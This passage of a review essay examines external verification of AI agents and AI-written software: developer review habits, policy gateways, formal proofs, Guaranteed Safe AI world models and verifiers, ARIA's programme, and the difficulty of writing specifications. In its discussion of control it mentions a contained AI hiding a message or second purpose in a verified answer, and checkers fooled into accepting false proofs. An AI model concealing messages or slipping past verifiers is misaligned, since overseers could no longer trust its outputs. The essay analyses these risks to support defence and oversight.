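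The record also omits harm that nobody notices. An access rule that lets the wrong people read a document, for example, may never be reported. Teams that verify their software also tend to be unusually careful and to choose components with clear specifications, which partly explains their low bug counts.

Operators could fill some of these gaps by recording every change a gate rejects, having people judge a sample of the rejections, and counting how many accepted changes they later have to undo. That would give rough estimates of how often the gate stops good changes and passes bad ones. The estimates would still leave out accepted changes whose harm nobody notices.

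### How developers check agents now

Most developers who use coding agents rely on their own reading of the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 of them in August and September 2026. Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce. The respondents nevertheless used these methods to review it:

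| Method | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Comparing the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspecting the changed lines | 56% |
| Automated tests or integration checks | 38% |
| Review by another developer | 21% |
| Review by another AI tool | 12% |

About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code. Given the sizes of the two groups, at least 42 people must have said both that they review this way and that such review can't keep up. Some of them may review carefully and let the work pile up, or may count a review as careful without checking every line.

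The developers also decide which actions an agent may take while it works, such as running a command or contacting an outside service, and they were less careful here. About 64% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, as did 61% of those who reviewed code carefully. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who had not (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much each person used agents.

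The respondents were describing their own habits, and the sample does not represent developers in general. Nearly two thirds lived in the United States, and the researchers discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, many because the respondents had finished implausibly fast. The exact percentages could easily differ elsewhere, but the finding about approvals fits earlier research, which found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

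A program that applies fixed rules isn't subject to warning fatigue. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service in March that takes over this kind of approval. The service places a gateway between an agent and its tools and checks each of the agent's requests against rules written in Cedar. AWS states that the gateway blocks everything by default, and the customer's rules then allow particular actions under particular conditions. Because the rules are separate from the agent's code, a security team can change them without changing that code.

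Like TACIT's types, the gateway does not check whether an agent uses its permissions correctly. For example, a rule can let an agent pay refunds of up to $100, but the gateway cannot check whether a customer is owed a refund.

The rules can also be wrong. Customers can write them in Cedar, or describe them in plain English and have the service draft the Cedar version. The service then checks that the draft fits the tools' definitions and, according to AWS, uses automated reasoning to test some safety conditions. Someone who knows what the customer wants still has to read the draft, since a well-formed rule may allow too much.

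## Arguments about how far external verification can extend

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from networks, programs and mathematics, where people had at least some precise rules to check against. Some researchers expect verifiers to spread to most software, and a few want to use them to control AI systems that act in the physical world. Critics answer that precise rules are rare outside a few fields, and that making proofs easier to produce will not change this.

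### If proofs become cheap

The optimistic argument is that language models could make formal proof affordable for most software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel that researchers had proved correct by 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, which is about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. For most software, tolerating bugs costs less than proving the code correct. If a language model writes the proof, however, people have less work to do, and the model's mistakes do little harm because the proof checker rejects them. Kleppmann expects that programmers will eventually read only the specification and ignore the code, as they already ignore the machine code that compilers produce.

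The forecast about cost has held up. Within a year, Claude proved the VeriContest theorems for about $1.35 each. The comparison with compilers is weaker. A program's source code determines what the machine code must compute, whereas a specification usually covers only part of what a program should do. Someone who never reads the code is less likely to notice what the specification leaves out.

De Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* suggests a way to write a complete specification. A person and an AI first write a simple program that is slow but obviously correct. The AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same results. A sorting function that returned an empty list would fail this check, because the slow version returns the whole list in order. But any misunderstanding in the slow program carries over to the fast one. Two programs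 with the same results can also differ in other ways. De Moura gives the example of encryption software, which needs a separate specification that its running time doesn't depend on the secret key, because otherwise an attacker could learn about the key by timing the software.

De Moura also expects verified parts to fit together correctly by construction. This follows if the specifications state everything that each part relies on. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the specifications omitted some of this, and most of the bugs were where verified parts met unverified code.

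### Proofs about actions in the world

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extends proof-carrying code from programs to machines. Under this plan, a DNA synthesiser, a drone or an AI chip would not operate until it had checked a proof that the action was safe. People would write the safety requirements, with help from AI. The proofs could be trusted whatever the aims of the AI that wrote them, because even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem. The Lean bugs of 2026 are a reason for caution, since such a system may still get a faulty checker to accept one.

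Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to write, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password would satisfy this requirement. They mention that for 15 years the code guarding US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000. Even a lock proven to open only with the correct code would have opened for anyone who tried eight zeros.

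Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general scheme with three parts. For an AI system that controls a power grid, they might look like this:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, such as how voltages respond when a line switches off.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, such as a chance of less than one in a million per day that a voltage leaves its safe range.
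- The verifier proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

The AI's outputs reach the grid only through the verifier, so the AI itself can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot give comparable assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

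They also rank the options for each part. World models range from simulators that nobody can inspect to simplifications of the laws of physics that are proven faithful. Specifications range from human judges' impressions to a complete statement of what people want in every situation. Even a readable proof, the highest-ranked option for the verifier, adds little if the world model ranks near the bottom.

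Neither plan requires verifying a large neural network directly, which Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers intractable even for a model with a few billion parameters. Tegmark and Omohundro would instead have AI turn what a network has learned into an ordinary program. Tegmark describes a toy case in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A network learned to add, software extracted its method as Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit programs can match machine learning at the tasks it does best. The addition example doesn't resolve this doubt, because people could already write a program for addition.

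### Models that nobody can fully check

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, and someone still has to establish that the symbols describe the world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check covered software bugs, but not a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

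Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that proving a stretch of DNA harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of it at the start. Hatfield-Dodds thinks Tegmark and Omohundro are asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

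In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Ammann answers that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough if the specification requires no more. For a virus, Ammann would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. Because this bound is conservative, the check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

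This is a good answer to the demand for a whole simulated body, but the bound holds only if the predictions about proteins never miss a match. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, inserting the DNA directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest option, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. An engineer can specify that as a comparison with a list of sequences, though the list would not include a new pathogen.

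Dalrymple and colleagues' guarantee accounts for errors in the model. If the model has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong at each step, a plan shown to be safe in the model for *n* steps has at least a (1 − *ε*)ⁿ chance of being safe in reality. With an *ε* of 1 in 10,000, that lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000.

Someone has to establish *ε*, and testing the model on ordinary data may underestimate it, because an AI searching for a plan that passes may find the places where the model is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a model is safe to act on. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models whose errors people can measure and analyse formally. That would help most if the measurements covered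 the unusual situations a search might find.

A further defence is to watch for errors while the system runs. Ammann describes a design with two controllers, one advanced and one simple and cautious. The verifier checks, a couple of steps ahead, that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety, and switches to it before that stops being true. It doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee because it tests the model that the guarantee depends on, though a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring works if the error shows before the harm is done and there is a safe state to return to, which may be true of a power grid but isn't true of a virus that has already spread.

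A contained AI might also hide a message or a second purpose in an answer that passes verification. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that no other answer meets the specification, so that the AI can only give that answer or withhold it. Most engineering tasks have several acceptable answers, and for these Ammann proposes limiting the AI's freedom to choose among them.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem to convincing people that the world model is right, and would prefer experts to analyse the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to challenge, and with a proof people don't have to argue about what follows from them. When the whole dispute is about the assumptions, as with unfamiliar DNA, a proof does little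 to resolve it.

The two sides also disagree about how much AI can help. Dickson expects AI to speed up proofs long before it speeds up modelling, while Ammann expects it to draft models for experts to audit. In Hè's network experiment, a language model wrote most of the rules, and evidence from an emulator exposed the model's mistakes. This supports Ammann's view for engineered systems, but nobody has a comparable emulator for the human body.

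### What became of the programme

A working demonstration would settle more of this debate than further argument. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a £59 million attempt, whose first director was Dalrymple. The early 2024 plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

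The programme has since narrowed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved so fast that it no longer made sense to train specialised ones. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that training to tools for modelling and proof. The programme then dropped a planned second round of physical-world projects and put cybersecurity first, according to its page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Existing projects continued, including one that models pharmaceutical supply chains. Ammann, who has taken over as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027.

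ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so it is not evidence that world models failed. But the change leaves the boldest claims mostly untested and moves the programme towards software, where Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds already accepted that verification is useful. An earlier American programme had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even aboard a piloted helicopter. Guarantees about the physical world remain a research aim. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes them but notes that the models are hard to build.

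### Software without a specification

Verifying ordinary software requires a specification, though not a model of biology. Mike Dodds works at Galois, which verifies software for clients. In the company's *Specifications Don't Exist*, Dodds (2025) observes that when a system has a useful specification, it is usually the case that the mathematics is fairly simple and easy to reason about, the system has a clear boundary, designers and users agree on what it should do, and the specification survives small changes. Compilers and encryption libraries, which are among the field's best-known successes, have these traits. Dodds considers such systems a tiny and unrepresentative niche.

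Galois spent several years trying to specify the PDF file format, which already has a well-maintained written standard. Many real files break the standard, and because users blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, every reader repairs bad files in its own way. Two readers may interpret the same file differently, with no agreement on which is right. The finished specification didn't describe what existing readers do or settle what they should do, and making proofs easier to produce would not have solved either problem.

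Livshits (2026) argues in *The Specification Spectrum* that a complete specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application. Kleppmann considers specifications easier than handwritten proofs, and de Moura considers them easier than highly optimized programs. These are different comparisons, so all three may be right. Whichever comparison is used, writing the specification will be the main remaining work if AI makes programs and proofs nearly effortless to produce.

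In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify software in general, because engineers can design new systems to be verifiable. The same argument applies to the worry about undecidable properties. It works for a new system with few ties to old ones, but a new PDF reader, for example, still has to open old files.

Livshits and Dodds both see more promise in partial specifications, which are easier to write because they leave things out. One example is Rust's memory rules, which exclude a whole class of errors without defining what a program is for. Another is property-based testing, in which a programmer states a general rule and a tool checks it on thousands of random inputs. But even an expert's example can leave out too much. Livshits's rule for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, so a function that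 returns an empty list would pass.

Language models could draft fuller specifications for people to review. Kleppmann considers the loss of subtleties in translation a manageable risk. However, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that the translations are usually well-formed but often wrong in meaning, so a check based on them can give false assurance.

Reviewers can miss such errors. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required every returned element to be in both lists and allowed no repeats, but did not require the function to return all the shared elements, so an empty list would again pass. An automatic test found the omission.

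People may do better with examples than with formulas. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which has a model write several versions of a program, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a given output is right. For instance, it might ask whether the result should contain 2 once or twice when both input lists contain it twice. In a small study of 15 professional programmers, which used short benchmark problems, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. However, the method misses any mistake that all the versions share, as do Clarify's questions about router filters.

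### Keeping specifications current

A correct specification can become wrong even if nobody edits it. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* notes that people must update specifications when the requirements, the program or the verification tools change. Dodds often finds that a client's system departs from its specification, and clients typically give explanations such as "we changed that 6 months ago". Livshits adds that an outside library can change within hours or days and break assumptions that nobody wrote down.

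Proofs that are easy to produce help with only some of these changes. If an agent edits the program, a model can supply a new proof and the verifier can check the program again. But if a company lowers its limit on automatic refunds from $100 to $50 and forgets to update the verifier's rule, the verifier will keep accepting $80 refunds without any warning. Ammann notes that developers can reuse a world model and a specification for each new AI system, which spreads the cost of building them. This saves more money in fields that change more slowly than AI models do, such as the physics of a power grid, than in a business that revises its rules every month.

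### Four domains compared

Optimists about external verification can point to compilers and mathematics, and critics can point to viruses and PDF files. Four features of a domain explain much of the difference: whether people know its rules precisely, whether they can state harm as a property of the change, whether the checker covers everything the change affects, and whether people can undo a bad change.

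| | Proof of a fixed theorem | Router filter | Payment service | Medical recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules precisely known | Yes | Mostly, apart from vendors' quirks | For the accounts, but not for fraud | No |
| Harm is a property of the change | Yes, an invalid step | For forbidden traffic, but not for every need | For double payments, but not for unwanted ones | Only for simple errors, such as an excessive dose |
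| Checker sees everything affected | Yes | Packet paths, but not congestion | Its own records, but not other banks' | The patient's record, but not the patient |
| Bad change can be undone | Usually | Usually, within minutes | Sometimes | Often not |

A proof does well on all four once experts have agreed on the statement and its definitions. If a bug in the kernel lets a false proof through, mathematicians can withdraw the result, though they may also have to revisit later work that relied on it.

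A team can make the security rule for a router filter nearly complete by listing the permitted connections and forbidding all others. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections once ran on dedicated wires and now use the internet. Listing permitted connections suits these links because each one joins two known points. The team can still forget a connection that people need, as in the payroll example, but someone will probably complain, and restoring the old filter is quick unless the new one also blocks the engineers' access.

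A payment service has precise accounting rules. Money that leaves one account must arrive in another, and no instruction may take effect twice. But a checker can apply these rules only to the events it can see. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) points out that monitors reading different logs of the same run may reach different verdicts on whether it broke a rule. For example, if a connection fails just after a bank sends a payment, the bank's log could show a completed payment and the service's log a failed one. A checker that reads only the service's log would then accept a second attempt as correct.

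Rejecting an action is not always safe here either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes an experiment with agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the unsafe steps did not reliably lead to tasks being completed safely. If an agent charges a customer and then cannot book the flight, the customer is worse off. A payment service can do better on the fourth feature by holding large payments for a day, which gives people time to notice problems the checker could not detect.

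External verification works worst in medicine. One of the examples from Dalrymple and colleagues is a diagnostic agent whose specification is to diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment, and whose world model describes human physiology and disease. That specification states a goal but gives a checker nothing to test, and nobody has such a world model. Harm is also hard to attribute to a single recommendation, because the right drug can injure one patient and the wrong drug may leave another unharmed. A specification would have to address risks across many similar patients, using figures from clinical trials rather than known laws.

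Much also depends on what the patient does with the advice. Ammann concedes that the approach suits neither chatbots nor problems that depend on what individual people do. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a conservative model of human psychology.

A hospital could still check such a system's proposals against narrower rules. A verifier can reject a dose above the maximum, a drug that reacts badly with another on the patient's list, or a drug the patient is recorded as being allergic to. These checks would prevent some serious mistakes, no matter who made them. But they would not block a safe dose of a drug for a disease the patient does not have.
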